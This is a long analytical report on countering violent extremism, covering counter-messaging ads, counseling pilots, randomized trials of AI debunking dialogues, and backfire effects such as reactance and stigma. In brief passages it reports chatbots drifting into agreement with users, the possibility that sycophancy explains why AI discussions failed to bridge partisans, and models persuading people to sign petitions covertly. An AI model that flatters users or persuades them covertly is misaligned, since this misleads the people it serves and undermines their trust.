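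Research on public replies, where a stranger objects under somebody's post, complicates the case for a gentle tone. *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits* compared similar newcomers within hateful Reddit forums. Polite objections didn't make them any more likely to leave, while a single hostile one made them much less likely to keep taking part. But a newcomer who leaves after an insult may take the same views elsewhere. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2026), a later version covering 16,513 newcomers, raises the possibility that hostility hardens people's positions. Because hostility made people stop taking part, it is of little use to an assistant that needs its user to keep talking.

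### Answering a search with an advertisement

Private messages take a lot of staff time. The Redirect Method, which Google's sister company Jigsaw and the firm Moonshot piloted in 2016, replaces them with advertising. When someone searches for extremist material, an advertisement in the results links to videos that offer a different view. The method uses existing videos, some of which were not made to counter extremism, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network (2023), a European network of practitioners. Later versions link to a counseling service.

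The share of people who click on the ads has been fairly steady, and respectable for online advertising. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) summarizes a RAND Corporation evaluation in which the share was 3.2 percent for jihadist searches and 2.2 percent for far-right ones. Axios' *'Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reports 1,300 redirections in 56,000 attempts, or 2.3 percent. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* reports about 4,500 clicks from over 200,000 showings in a later American campaign.

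Most people who click don't watch the videos for long. RAND found average viewing times of 10 to 59 seconds. Moonshot's *Redirect Method Canada* reports 3,960 video views and 58 hours of viewing, or about 53 seconds per view. Such short viewing is unlikely to undo an ideology, and RAND didn't test whether the videos changed anyone's attitudes or behavior.

A practitioner interviewed in On the Media's *Redirecting Extremism's Recruits* saw a small group of people engage less with Islamic State material after a campaign, but declined to call the method a "silver bullet". He argued that three minutes spent on his videos are three minutes not spent on Islamic State propaganda. That is a reasonable defense of a cheap advertisement, but he is claiming much less than deradicalization.

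It is also hard to know who clicked. User A, the student, might type the same words into Google as a committed supporter. Moonshot concedes that a search doesn't reveal a person's intent, so a high click rate could mean the advertisement reached many extremists or many curious people.

From 2019, Facebook tried something similar in its own search function. People who entered any of 191 terms associated with neo-Nazis or white supremacists saw a link to an organization that helps people leave such movements, either Life After Hate in the United States or Exit Australia. Gizmodo Australia reported that Moonshot declared the pilot a success. The evaluation Facebook commissioned from Moonshot, *Facebook Redirect Programme*, examined the search terms, the route from Facebook to the organizations' websites, and whether the pilot could serve as a model for others, none of which shows whether anyone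 left a movement.

Other online campaigns have the same gap in evidence. Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024), in *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, found 30 evaluations of 25 real campaigns and concluded that evidence of their effectiveness remains limited. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, point out that evaluators often count how many people saw a message but rarely measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs or behavior.

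### From 44,508 advertisements to four clients

A Canadian pilot tracked people further than most similar projects. From April 2021 to March 2022, Moonshot worked with counseling teams in Ontario and Quebec to reach people who looked for violent far-right or incel material. (Incels are men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners, and some of their online communities promote hatred of women.) The pilot's advertisements mentioned anger, exhaustion or isolation and offered a confidential conversation. The teams included therapists, youth workers and a psychiatrist, and could also help with jobs or addiction.

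Moonshot's *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* reports the results of advertising counseling on Google and YouTube. The advertisements appeared 44,508 times and led 786 people to a counseling website, 22 of whom started a conversation. Four registered with a service and stayed for several months, while some others got online counseling without registering. That is one registered client for roughly every 11,000 showings, though the same person may have seen several advertisements.

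The 22 included people like User B. Loneliness was the most common grievance, and some callers voiced fears that resembled the "Great Replacement" theory. The counselors did not consider all the callers high-risk. At least one person who had described violent impulses found what Moonshot calls hopeful alternatives. That is a good result for that person, but it was reported by the organizations that ran the pilot, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pilot.

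Even this small demand strained the services. One team said it could not have coped if all 15 of its clients had texted on the same day. Nearly two thirds of those who made contact did so in the evening or at a weekend, when counselors were often off duty.

The newest figures are from New Zealand. Moonshot's *Somewhere Trusted to Turn* covers March to December 2025 and a broader audience, including people who look for gang material or gore. Gore accounted for nearly half of the clicks on Google, so we can learn less about extremism from these results than from the Canadian ones.

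| Step | Counter Conversations | Ontario and Quebec | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | 569 people messaged | 44,508 advertisements shown | 178,717 advertisements shown |
| First response | 112 replied | 786 visited the website | 4,174 clicks; 759 people used the website |
| Contact with a counselor | 76 exchanged five or more messages | 22 started a conversation | 8 asked for help |
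| Furthest recorded result | 8 showed a sign of impact | 4 registered and stayed for months | None beyond asking for help |

The columns can't be used to rank the projects, because a private message costs far more than an advertisement and a conversation counted as "sustained" at only five messages. In each project, though, most people dropped out before a counselor could do much. In New Zealand, visitors to the website focused most on the answers about confidentiality and independence from the authorities. Fear of being reported may be one reason so few went on to ask for help.

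In New Zealand, advertisements shown to people searching for a way out of violent or incel communities, or for a support group, got five clicks from 46 showings, a rate of 11 percent compared with 2.3 percent overall. Five clicks are too few to prove much, but User C, the frightened member of a violent group, might make this kind of search.

Longer-term results are still missing. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Canada Centre for Community Engagement and Prevention of Violence* (2026) found that the government center, which supported the Canadian pilot, did relevant and well-coordinated work, but limited outcome data made longer-term results hard to judge.

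### When the user starts the conversation

An assistant doesn't have to find people or persuade them to answer. Four in five of the people ISD contacted did not reply. Of the 112 who did, eight (7 percent) showed a sign of impact, compared with 1.4 percent of everyone contacted. It would be a mistake to expect 7 percent from an assistant's users, because the people who wrote back to ISD had chosen to answer a stranger who was usually asking about their views. B may have opened the assistant for help with a history essay and mentioned the replacement theory in passing.

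A company also couldn't use ISD's measure of sustained engagement. Five messages from a far-right activist to an unknown counselor suggest some willingness to talk, but B might send a chatbot five messages just to finish an essay. A better sign would be B returning to the subject unprompted or asking where to find someone to talk to.

Software's clearest advantage is availability. It can reply immediately at any hour, and it can talk to all 15 of the Canadian team's clients on the same day. If quick replies did keep ISD's conversations going, an assistant should be good at keeping people talking. None of these projects properly tested whether the conversations change what people believe, so the evidence on that has to come from trials of AI dialogues.

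The assistant also starts with less information than ISD's writers, who had read a profile of each person. It may know only what the user has typed, and it has no life story to share. In the 2015 pilot, anonymous writers seemed to find it harder to keep a conversation going, and one person replied to an anonymous former extremist, "You are hiding behind a name." An assistant that is open about being software is at least not hiding its identity.

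Its purpose is harder to handle. Users expect an assistant to correct B's claim and return to the essay. If it keeps steering B back to the subject of the claim, it has begun an intervention B didn't ask for, and B might react like the seven people who learned why ISD was writing to them.

ISD thought the most valuable sign of success was someone asking to continue by phone or in person, because this could lead to longer support. The four registered clients in Canada could turn to a whole team. An assistant that wins C's trust can't connect C with that kind of support unless it can name a service that will answer, preferably in the evening.

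## What a conversation with an AI system can change

Researchers have tested AI dialogues much more rigorously than exit programs or online outreach. They ask people how strongly they hold a belief, randomly assign some to an AI system that argues against it and others to a chat about something harmless, and then ask again. Random assignment removes most of the selection problem that makes the success rates of exit programs hard to interpret. The weakness of these trials is that most participants are ordinary adults on paid survey sites, and there appears to be no published trial with members of extremist groups or people who sympathize with violent ones.

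### The first debunking dialogues

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced the debunking dialogue in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons, which differ from person to person. Many psychologists had concluded instead that facts hardly affect conspiracy theorists, because the theories satisfy a need for certainty, control or uniqueness.

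Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. An AI model condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received their reasons and rating, then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes. The control group talked to the same model about a neutral subject, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

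Belief fell more among participants who discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first of the two main experiments and 12.3 points in the second. Those who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. In the first experiment, nearly three quarters of them still leaned toward the theory afterward, but 27 percent doubted it more than they believed it, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief had not measurably recovered when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

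The conversations had a smaller effect, about 6 points, on people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world. Even this smaller effect counts against the idea that committed believers are immune to evidence. But a committed extremist would presumably be at least as invested as these people, and Costello and his colleagues say it is not yet known whether the method works on people active in conspiracy groups.

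### Argument and labels

GPT-4 Turbo is long outdated, but other models have produced similar results. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic theories more likely true than false. One of the six was a Jewish plot to change the makeup of the American population, a version of the "Great Replacement" theory that User B, the lonely 17-year-old, repeats. The researchers told Claude to make the strongest case it could, without flattery, and to focus on facts instead of scolding.

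The study also included a group whose beliefs were labeled but not argued against. These participants chatted about working from home, like the control group, and then read a message saying that an AI had classified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

Belief fell 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the plain chat, and 9.3 points more than after the label. The label alone therefore reduced belief by about 4 points more than the plain chat did. Under its rule for users vulnerable to radicalization, OpenAI asks its models to mention that an ideology is harmful and widely discredited. That statement alone is much like the label, so B would probably need to hear the reasons too.

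The label also helps answer the objection that participants lower their ratings to please the researchers. Participants who read the message could guess what the researchers wanted, but they changed their ratings much less than those who heard the arguments.

People's reasons varied widely. Among the 112 participants who discussed the Great Replacement, 60 percent of the claims made in its support came from only one participant each. No leaflet could answer them all, but an assistant can ask B for a reason and respond to it. According to Rabb and colleagues, earlier experiments had found that the facts in the replies account for most of the effect, and that the effect persists when participants think they are talking to a human expert.

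Average confidence in the theory among those who had the dialogue was 82 beforehand, 67 immediately afterwards and 70 about five weeks later, so the average participant still thought it was probably true. An estimated 49 percent of the immediate change remained at that point. This is lower than the share calculated from the three averages, mainly because the control group's ratings also drifted toward the middle.

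The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, supported the study. Its announcement, *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), also reported a 25 percent rise in favorability toward Jews. That figure covers only the 266 participants who began with an unfavorable view. Favorability across the whole sample did not change significantly. The subgroup's average rose about 7 points from roughly 29 on a 100-point scale, which was still unfavorable. A month later, the groups no longer differed significantly in these attitudes when compared directly.

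### Support for political violence

Support for violence is the most relevant outcome for deradicalization, and one of these trials measured it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that recruited Americans about a week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,042 who suspected a conspiracy either discussed it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a list of established facts, or chatted about cats and dogs. Belief in a conspiracy fell 7.5 points more after the discussion than after the chat about pets, and 6.5 points more than after reading the list.

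Participants then answered four questions about violence. They rated how justified it is for their own side to use violence for political goals, and how justified it is if the other party wins the next presidential election. They also rated whether it is ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other side's leaders, or to harass an ordinary opponent online until that person is frightened.

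The dialogue had no significant effect on support for political violence. Average support was 12.1 out of 100 after the debunking dialogue, 12.0 after the chat about pets and 9.9 after the list of facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that support was already too low to fall much. This is plausible, and it means we can't tell from the trial whether the same conversation would affect someone who starts at 80, such as User D, who calls violence justified and names a target. The trial does show that reducing belief in a conspiracy around a political killing doesn't automatically reduce support for political violence.

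Kirk died after the model's training data ended. Although the researchers gave the model the facts, it wrongly claimed in 34 of the trial's conversations that he had not been murdered. That error is unlikely to reassure a user who already suspects a cover-up. Extremists will often want to discuss the latest attack, so assistants need current information.

### Hostility toward other groups

Extremist ideologies combine factual claims with hostility, which facts may not reduce. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of conversation in three experiments with 1,358 participants in total. The debunking conversation corrected misconceptions about refugees. The interview consisted of open questions, without any facts or counterarguments. The empathy conversation focused on refugees' feelings, and in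 the roleplay, participants took the part of a refugee leaving home and reaching a border.

Among 554 people in Britain, the roleplay raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points compared with a neutral chat. The empathy conversation raised it by 3.6 points and the interview by 2.9, while debunking raised it by 1.1, which was not statistically significant. Debunking worked among 250 people in Kenya, where it raised support by 6.9 points, but the roleplay again had the largest effect, at 12.6 points. None of the conversations changed participants' general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem.

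The researchers think that attitudes toward refugees depend more on perceived threats and identity than on facts. That would explain why debunking can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory but did little to improve British participants' attitudes toward refugees. However, the roleplay was twice as long as the other conversations. The British participants also leaned slightly to the left, and people who hate refugees might refuse to play one.

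The interview had a weak result even though it resembles how Jeff, the coach at Exit Sweden, works in a first meeting. Six exchanges of open questions may achieve little without a relationship. Or such questions may work mainly on people who already have doubts, like Jeff's visitors but unlike most survey participants.

Two American studies tried to reduce hostility between political parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party. In the largest experiment, 1,104 Democrats either asked a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy for five minutes or talked about pets. Right after the conversation, those who had asked about policy felt 9.8 points warmer toward Republicans than those who had talked about pets. A week later the difference was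 1 point and no longer statistically significant. With a statistical method better suited to the many very low scores, about a fifth of the effect remained.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, gave 1,983 Americans a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. People became less polarized when the chatbot defied their expectations. An opponent who agreed with them reduced the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 5 points, compared with an ally who agreed. An ally who disagreed reduced it by about 3 points, mostly because participants cooled toward their own side. But people did not change their own position on the issue. When the researchers asked again at least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that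 people who had talked to an ally who disagreed saw their party as further from their own position.

That exception suggests that User C, the doubting member of a violent group, could be influenced more by learning that others on C's own side disagree with C than by another argument from outside. An assistant could tell C about real members who came to disagree.

### How long the changes last

The trials used different scales, so the sizes in the table are not directly comparable.

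| Trial | Participants | Immediate effect of the AI dialogue | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories | Belief down 12 to 17 points | No measurable fading after two months |
| Rabb and colleagues | 1,224 believers in antisemitic theories | Belief down 13 points | About half left after five weeks |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Kirk trial | 1,042 people who suspected a conspiracy | Belief down 7 points; no effect on support for violence | No significant effect on beliefs about another attack a month later |
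| Bashardoust and colleagues, follow-up trial | 554 people in Britain | Support for refugees up 8 points after roleplay | Up 6 points after two weeks, not significant |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, follow-up trial | 1,104 Democrats | Warmth toward Republicans up 10 points | Up 1 point after a week, not significant |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,983 Democrats and Republicans | Gap in warmth down 3 to 5 points | Gone after a month |

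Changes in factual beliefs seem to last longer than changes in feelings. One likely reason is that people who learn why a claim is false can remember the reason, while the news and their friends renew their dislike of the other side. If so, the effect on B would depend on what B reads and whom B talks to after the conversation.

The evidence for this pattern is not entirely consistent. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials, each with over 800 Americans, in which a chatbot reduced polarization on contentious issues and the effects persisted after a month. The chatbot did about as well as paid humans and ordinary written text, although people enjoyed it more. The refugee trial is also less negative than it looks, because the estimated effect of the roleplay barely shrank in two weeks, although the study was too small to establish that it had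 lasted.

These chatbots were all instructed to change people's minds or play a part, unlike an ordinary assistant. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) came closer to testing an ordinary assistant in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models acting as a discussion partner. About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions moved in similar directions to those in deliberative polls, where citizens question experts and discuss an issue with people they disagree with.

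Deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the conversations with AI that Hewitt and colleagues studied did not. They consider sycophancy as one possible explanation, since a chatbot that tells both sides what they want to hear won't bring them together, but they didn't test this. They also measured opinions only immediately after the chat. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an ordinary assistant will moderate extreme views without being designed to.

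### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Exit Sweden's clients know from the start that their coach wants them to leave the movement. An assistant that was equally open about this aim might lose some of its influence. Orchinik and Rand (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans who discussed politics with a model instructed to shift their opinions. Some participants first read a warning that AI models can be told to persuade or manipulate people and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent.

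In one of the two experiments, another group also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no significant further difference. Once people expect persuasion, knowing its direction may not matter much. Participants' trust in generative AI in general didn't fall significantly either, so the warning seems to have made them more careful with this conversation in particular.

Being open about its aim would probably reduce an assistant's persuasive effect on B by less than half. The warning suggested bias and manipulation, while an honest assistant could tell B that it thinks the replacement theory is false and would like to explain why. The topics were also political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand caution that a warning may work differently when the subject is a factual belief such as a conspiracy theory. If the assistant's arguments are good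 and B can check them, its wish to persuade gives B less reason to discount them.

Even if openness did halve the effect, a developer would gain little from secrecy. Rabb and colleagues worry that believers could come to see the debunking itself as part of a conspiracy, and they suggest openness about the chatbot's goals and instructions as a remedy. Secrecy would also reduce belief by at most a few more points than openness, and that extra reduction might not last, while the developer would risk losing the user's trust altogether.

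### The nearest thing to a trial with extremists

The closest study of people who behave badly online is *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), in which chatbots talked with users who had posted toxic comments. The researchers recorded 553 conversations and analyzed 150 in detail. Some users reflected on what they had written or were open to changing, while others justified it, got frustrated or trolled the chatbot. The chatbots never replied angrily. A typical conversation had only three messages from each side. Posting an insult in a comment section is also very different from belonging to a violent group, and a thoughtful conversation doesn't show that anybody posted fewer insults afterwards.

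Several projects are building chatbots for prevention work, but they have not yet produced this kind of evidence. In Vienna, Blasiak and his colleagues are designing one with charities that work in deradicalization, youth work and violence prevention. The practitioners wanted chatbots only to support human relationships, and they worried about who would run such a system and what would happen to the information users disclosed. They thought one badly timed message, or discovering that a supposed person was a chatbot, could permanently put someone off seeking help.

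The workshops also showed that organizations and regions differ in how they approach people at an early stage, how they assess them and when they escalate a case, so there is no agreed procedure for a chatbot to follow. Blasiak concludes that responsible use would require clear limits, with chatbots handling only low-risk, early-stage cases and passing harder ones to people. He describes the possible benefits of chatbots in this field as largely untested.

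GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has described a prevention chatbot called CAPRI that already works within similar limits. Some users only want information or advice about something that worries them, while a small proportion of requests involve situations that need in-depth support. CAPRI makes no diagnoses and directs users to the appropriate service whenever a situation needs professional assessment. This role is close to what the Vienna practitioners want, and it is much easier for software than changing an extremist's mind.

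### From the trials to User B

The debunking trials changed beliefs like B's belief in the replacement theory, but B's case differs from those trials in several ways that make the same effect less likely.

The participants in the debunking trials were adults paid to finish a survey, while B is a minor who can close the window at any time. In an earlier trial by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 32 paid participants left during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the chat about pets, which had about half as many participants. Kim and colleagues found that people were least satisfied with chatbots that disagreed with them. The average effect would be smaller than in the trials if it included everyone who got bored or annoyed and left.

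The participants had also agreed to discuss their belief, set aside time to do so, and described the belief and their evidence for it. B mentioned the theory while writing a history essay. An assistant could reproduce some of the trial by asking what convinced B and offering to go through it, which takes one sentence and lets B say no. If B agrees, the situation is fairly similar to the experiment. Otherwise, the assistant can do little more than give a brief correction, and none of these trials tested a correction that short.

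The effect of a conversation may also depend on what the belief does for B. An assistant can answer the claim that somebody is organizing a replacement, because that claim can be checked, but it can't argue B out of being lonely. If B holds the theory mainly because it was in a video, the facts may be enough to shake it. If B has made friends in an online group and has to accept the theory to belong, B has a reason to return to it the next day. The smaller effect among people who rated their theory as very important is consistent with this, although Costello, Pennycook and Rand correctly note that the effect did not disappear.

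Finally, B hasn't done anything violent, so the behavior we hope for is that B never joins a violent group. None of the trials followed people long enough, or chose people at high enough risk, to measure that. At most, they support the claim that an assistant could make B somewhat less sure of the theory, perhaps for a month or more. That would be worthwhile, since the conversation takes ten minutes and costs almost nothing, but we have no basis for saying it would prevent violence.

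### From the trials to User C

Almost every step is weaker for C. Survey participants risk nothing by changing their minds, while C could lose friends, a home or physical safety. C also already has doubts and mainly lacks a way out, so a debunking dialogue may not help much.

Some trials suggest that AI can influence what people do. In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, participants talked either with a chatbot playing an opponent or with a chatbot about pets. They then had to spend three minutes either talking with a real opponent or thinking about their own death. Of those who had talked with the artificial opponent, 67 percent chose the real conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had talked about pets. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real British petitions, such as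 one against child poverty, without revealing that they were trying to persuade them.

Leaving an armed group is harder than signing a petition or talking to a stranger for three minutes. But contacting an exit program is also a small action, and it may be the most useful one an assistant could encourage. A person who won't call a counselor might first ask an assistant what happens on such a call. In their first experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues found that people were much less reluctant to talk to an artificial opponent than to a human one. Someone considering an exit program may likewise be less reluctant to talk to an assistant than to a stranger on a helpline.

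This would be a better subject for a trial than C's beliefs. An exit program could show visitors to its website either the usual contact page or the same page with an assistant that answers questions about confidentiality and safety. It could count how many people in each group got in touch and how many came to a first meeting. The program would not have to decide who was deradicalized, and nobody would have to go without help.

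### More sessions and a memory

A mentor meets a client for months, and most of these trials lasted between five and ten minutes. Several of the research teams think repeated conversations might produce a lasting change, though none of them tested it. A simple calculation shows what repetition could achieve if nothing else changed. Suppose each conversation adds a gain *g*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect right after each one approaches:

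*g ÷ (1 − r)*

Just before the next conversation, the accumulated gain has fallen to *r* times that amount. In the Democrats' trial, the gain was about 10 points and roughly a fifth survived a week. Weekly conversations would level off at about 12.5 points right after each chat and 2.5 just before the next, so most of the warmth would disappear every week. For the antisemitic theories, the gain was 13 points and about half survived a month. Monthly conversations would level off at about 26 points right after each chat and 13 just before the next, which would bring the average believer close to the midpoint of the scale.

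These are illustrations, because nobody knows whether the second conversation works as well as the first. The gains could shrink as the assistant runs out of new arguments, or the effect could fade more slowly each time, just as people forget facts more slowly after each review. Based on the calculation, repetition still seems more promising for B's factual beliefs than for any dislike of migrants behind them.

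With memory across sessions, the assistant could also recall which of B's reasons it had already answered and return to a point B had promised to look up. It could ask C how the call to the exit program went. It could also avoid agreeing with a claim it had disputed in an earlier session.

More sessions or a better memory would do little about the other gaps. The people who keep coming back will be the ones who enjoyed the earlier conversations, so a longer program may reach a narrower group. Longer contact also gives an assistant more time to drift into agreeing with the user, as the weaker chatbots in the ISD study did. Feeling understood by software every evening might make B less lonely or give B less reason to look for friends. Blasiak notes that we still lack evidence on how extended conversations with chatbots affect dependency and trust in human support.

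## When attempts to change extremist views backfire

AI dialogues lowered belief in conspiracy theories on average, but an average can hide people who moved the other way. An attempt can also do harm without changing a belief at all. People use the word "backfire" for at least five different outcomes:

- A correction strengthens the false belief.
- Pressure provokes resistance, which psychologists call reactance.
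- Someone who is treated as a suspect feels stigmatized and withdraws.
- Someone who might have sought help stops trusting those who offer it.
- A user whom one system rebuffs moves to another that agrees, which is displacement.

The remedy depends on why the attempt backfires. A gentler tone may reduce reactance, for example, but it won't reassure a user who fears that the assistant will call the police.

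### Corrections that strengthen a belief

The idea that facts make people hold their views more firmly comes largely from an experiment that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. Students read a mock news report suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and some versions added a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more convinced of the false claim. The idea soon appeared in policy advice. *Countering Extremist Speech Online* (Goldfien and Woolslayer, 2016) warned the US State Department that correcting beliefs often fails and can backfire.

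*Processing political misinformation* (2017) recounts that when Nyhan and Reifler tried their 2005 Iraq experiment again in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives too. They suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war. If so, corrections might still backfire with extremists, who care a great deal about their cause. But Nyhan and Reifler proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and larger studies have given it little support.

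In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. They told Poynter (2016) that most people moved at least part of the way toward the facts, most readily when the correction contradicted the other side. User B, the lonely 17-year-old, has heard the "Great Replacement" theory from people B may see as allies, so B will probably move less than average, but that would not be a backfire. People in both experiments in *Processing political misinformation* also ended up believing the false claims less than before.

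Some researchers also worried that repeating a false claim to correct it makes the claim more familiar and therefore more believable. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found only one clear demonstration of this, in an unpublished manuscript about a flu vaccine flyer. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) tested a terse correction that should have been especially likely to cause this problem, but did not reproduce it. An assistant can therefore restate B's claim before answering it.

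A more ordinary problem with corrections is that people often go on relying on a claim after accepting that it is false. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) also found mixed evidence of backfire among people who were skeptical of the correction. This deserves more research, because a user who thinks that technology companies are part of the plot will be skeptical of almost anything an assistant writes. None of these experiments recruited extremists, so they can't rule out backfire in someone like User D, who calls violence justified and names a target. But they do show that fear of backfire is a poor reason to leave B's claim uncorrected.

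### Resistance to pressure

Reactance is the hostile response people have when they feel someone is trying to take away their freedom to think or act as they choose. Because the pressure causes this response, even a true statement can provoke it when phrased as an order.

The best-known evidence that attempts to change extremist views can backfire comes from *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020), a randomized trial of messages meant to discredit extremist propaganda. The 886 participants, all American Muslims, read either a neutral passage about political systems or one of nine short messages against ISIS. Each message was attributed to the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector. Social messages described the suffering ISIS causes, political ones called its leaders liars who exploit lonely people, and religious ones quoted the Quran against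 killing.

Overall, the messages slightly reduced support for ISIS. But the researchers also looked at participants' need for closure, which is a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Earlier research had linked this trait to support for armed struggle among imprisoned members of ISIS and the Tamil Tigers. For five of the nine messages, the effect was significantly less favorable among people with a high need for closure. Bélanger and colleagues concluded that these messages had increased support for ISIS in the people most at risk. They advised governments and charities to stop using counter-narratives, or at least use them only after careful consideration.

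The data don't fully support that advice. The trial didn't measure how radical anyone was beforehand. It measured need for closure with two statements, and many peaceful people would agree with one of them, "I dislike unpredictable situations".

The five results are also not fully independent, because the researchers compared all nine messages with the same control group of roughly 90 people. In that group, people with a high need for closure supported ISIS somewhat less than the others did. If this was chance, it would have made several messages look harmful at once. The article's follow-up tests examine whether need for closure was associated with support for ISIS within each group. They don't directly test for backfire, which would mean that people with a high need for closure supported ISIS more after reading a message than similar people who had read the neutral passage.

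The sample is also odd. Almost half of the participants had a postgraduate degree, and support for ISIS averaged 3.03 on a 1-to-7 scale that included items such as "I would consider joining this group". That average is implausibly high, and some paid respondents may have chosen answers without reading the questions.

All three religious messages showed the unfavorable pattern, whoever delivered them, while none of the political ones did so significantly. The most effective message was a defector's attack on the leaders' motives, which lowered support by about 0.8 points. This fits former members' reports that disappointment with leaders drives more people out than a change of doctrine. If User C, the frightened member of a violent group, already suspects that the leaders are frauds, an assistant has more reason to ask about the leaders than to quote scripture.

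A later trial by Bélanger and other colleagues, described in Treacy and colleagues' review of real campaigns, makes reactance look less important. The 2,009 participants, all Sunni Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa, read one of two campaign messages or a neutral passage. The first message lowered scores on a scale of Islamic extremism, and the second raised them. But people who read the second message reported less reactance than the control group, so resistance to pressure can hardly explain the rise. They also agreed with the message more than the control group agreed with its passage. A company that chose its chatbot's replies by asking users which ones they agreed with could therefore pick a harmful one.

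Treacy and colleagues rated this trial low in quality. Its effects were small. Nobody measured participants' views beforehand, so the trial can't show whether more radical participants reacted differently. The only evaluation they rated highly tested a radio drama in West Africa with 2,904 people in 132 villages. The drama slightly reduced the belief that violence is justified but did not change most attitudes toward extremism.

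Researchers still lack a good trial that measures how radical participants are, randomly assigns them to see a message or not, and reports results for the most radical separately. Without one, the evidence for reactance in committed extremists is only suggestive. It justifies avoiding orders and threats, which have little benefit anyway, but it doesn't justify staying silent.

### Treating people as suspects

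Stigma can do harm even if no one tries to change the person's mind. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs* covers 33 evaluations from 2009 to 2019. Harmful effects came mostly from programs that singled out an ethnic or religious group or focused on surveillance. Programs that built up protective factors had better results. Many of the evaluations didn't measure harm, so the review probably leaves some out.

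*Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs* (Charkawi, Dunn and Bliuc, 2024) reviewed 74 evaluations and also found that some programs had made alienation and stigma more likely. About a third of the evaluations reported success, and 8 percent reported failure. Since program staff or evaluators usually decided what counted as success, the reported failure rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

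Britain's Prevent policy has attracted more criticism of this kind than any other program. Since 2015, the law has required schools and colleges to watch for signs of radicalization. Joel Busher and colleagues surveyed and interviewed staff in England and reported in 2017 that few thought the duty had stifled classroom discussion, but many worried it made Muslim students feel stigmatized. These are the staff's views, and students might have answered differently. In 2020, the consultancy Crest Advisory found that most British Muslims it polled had not heard of Prevent, and that after hearing a neutral description, a large majority supported it, at least with reservations. The two findings are compatible, because a policy can have broad support and still alienate the few people it questions. Those people matter most to a program that needs them to talk.

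An assistant could repeat the mistake on a much larger scale. Suppose User A, the student who asks why people join a terrorist group, mentions going to a mosque, and the assistant adds a warning about radicalization that it doesn't give A's classmates. A learns that the assistant treats Muslims as suspects. Developers can test for this fairly easily by sending the same question with different names and religions and comparing the replies.

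### A mentoring program that did harm

Long, friendly support can also backfire. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, tried to prevent delinquency by giving boys counselors. The organizers matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would take part. Counselors saw the boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps.

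The criminologist Joan McCord traced the participants about thirty years after the program ended. Two thirds of the men who had been counseled said the program had helped them. Yet the counseled men were more likely than the comparison group to have committed more than one crime and to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died had died younger. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few differences would have appeared by chance, but none of the significant ones favored the program. The damage may have been less lasting than it then seemed, since Brandon Welsh and colleagues reported in 2019, when most of the men had died, that the two groups did not differ in mortality.

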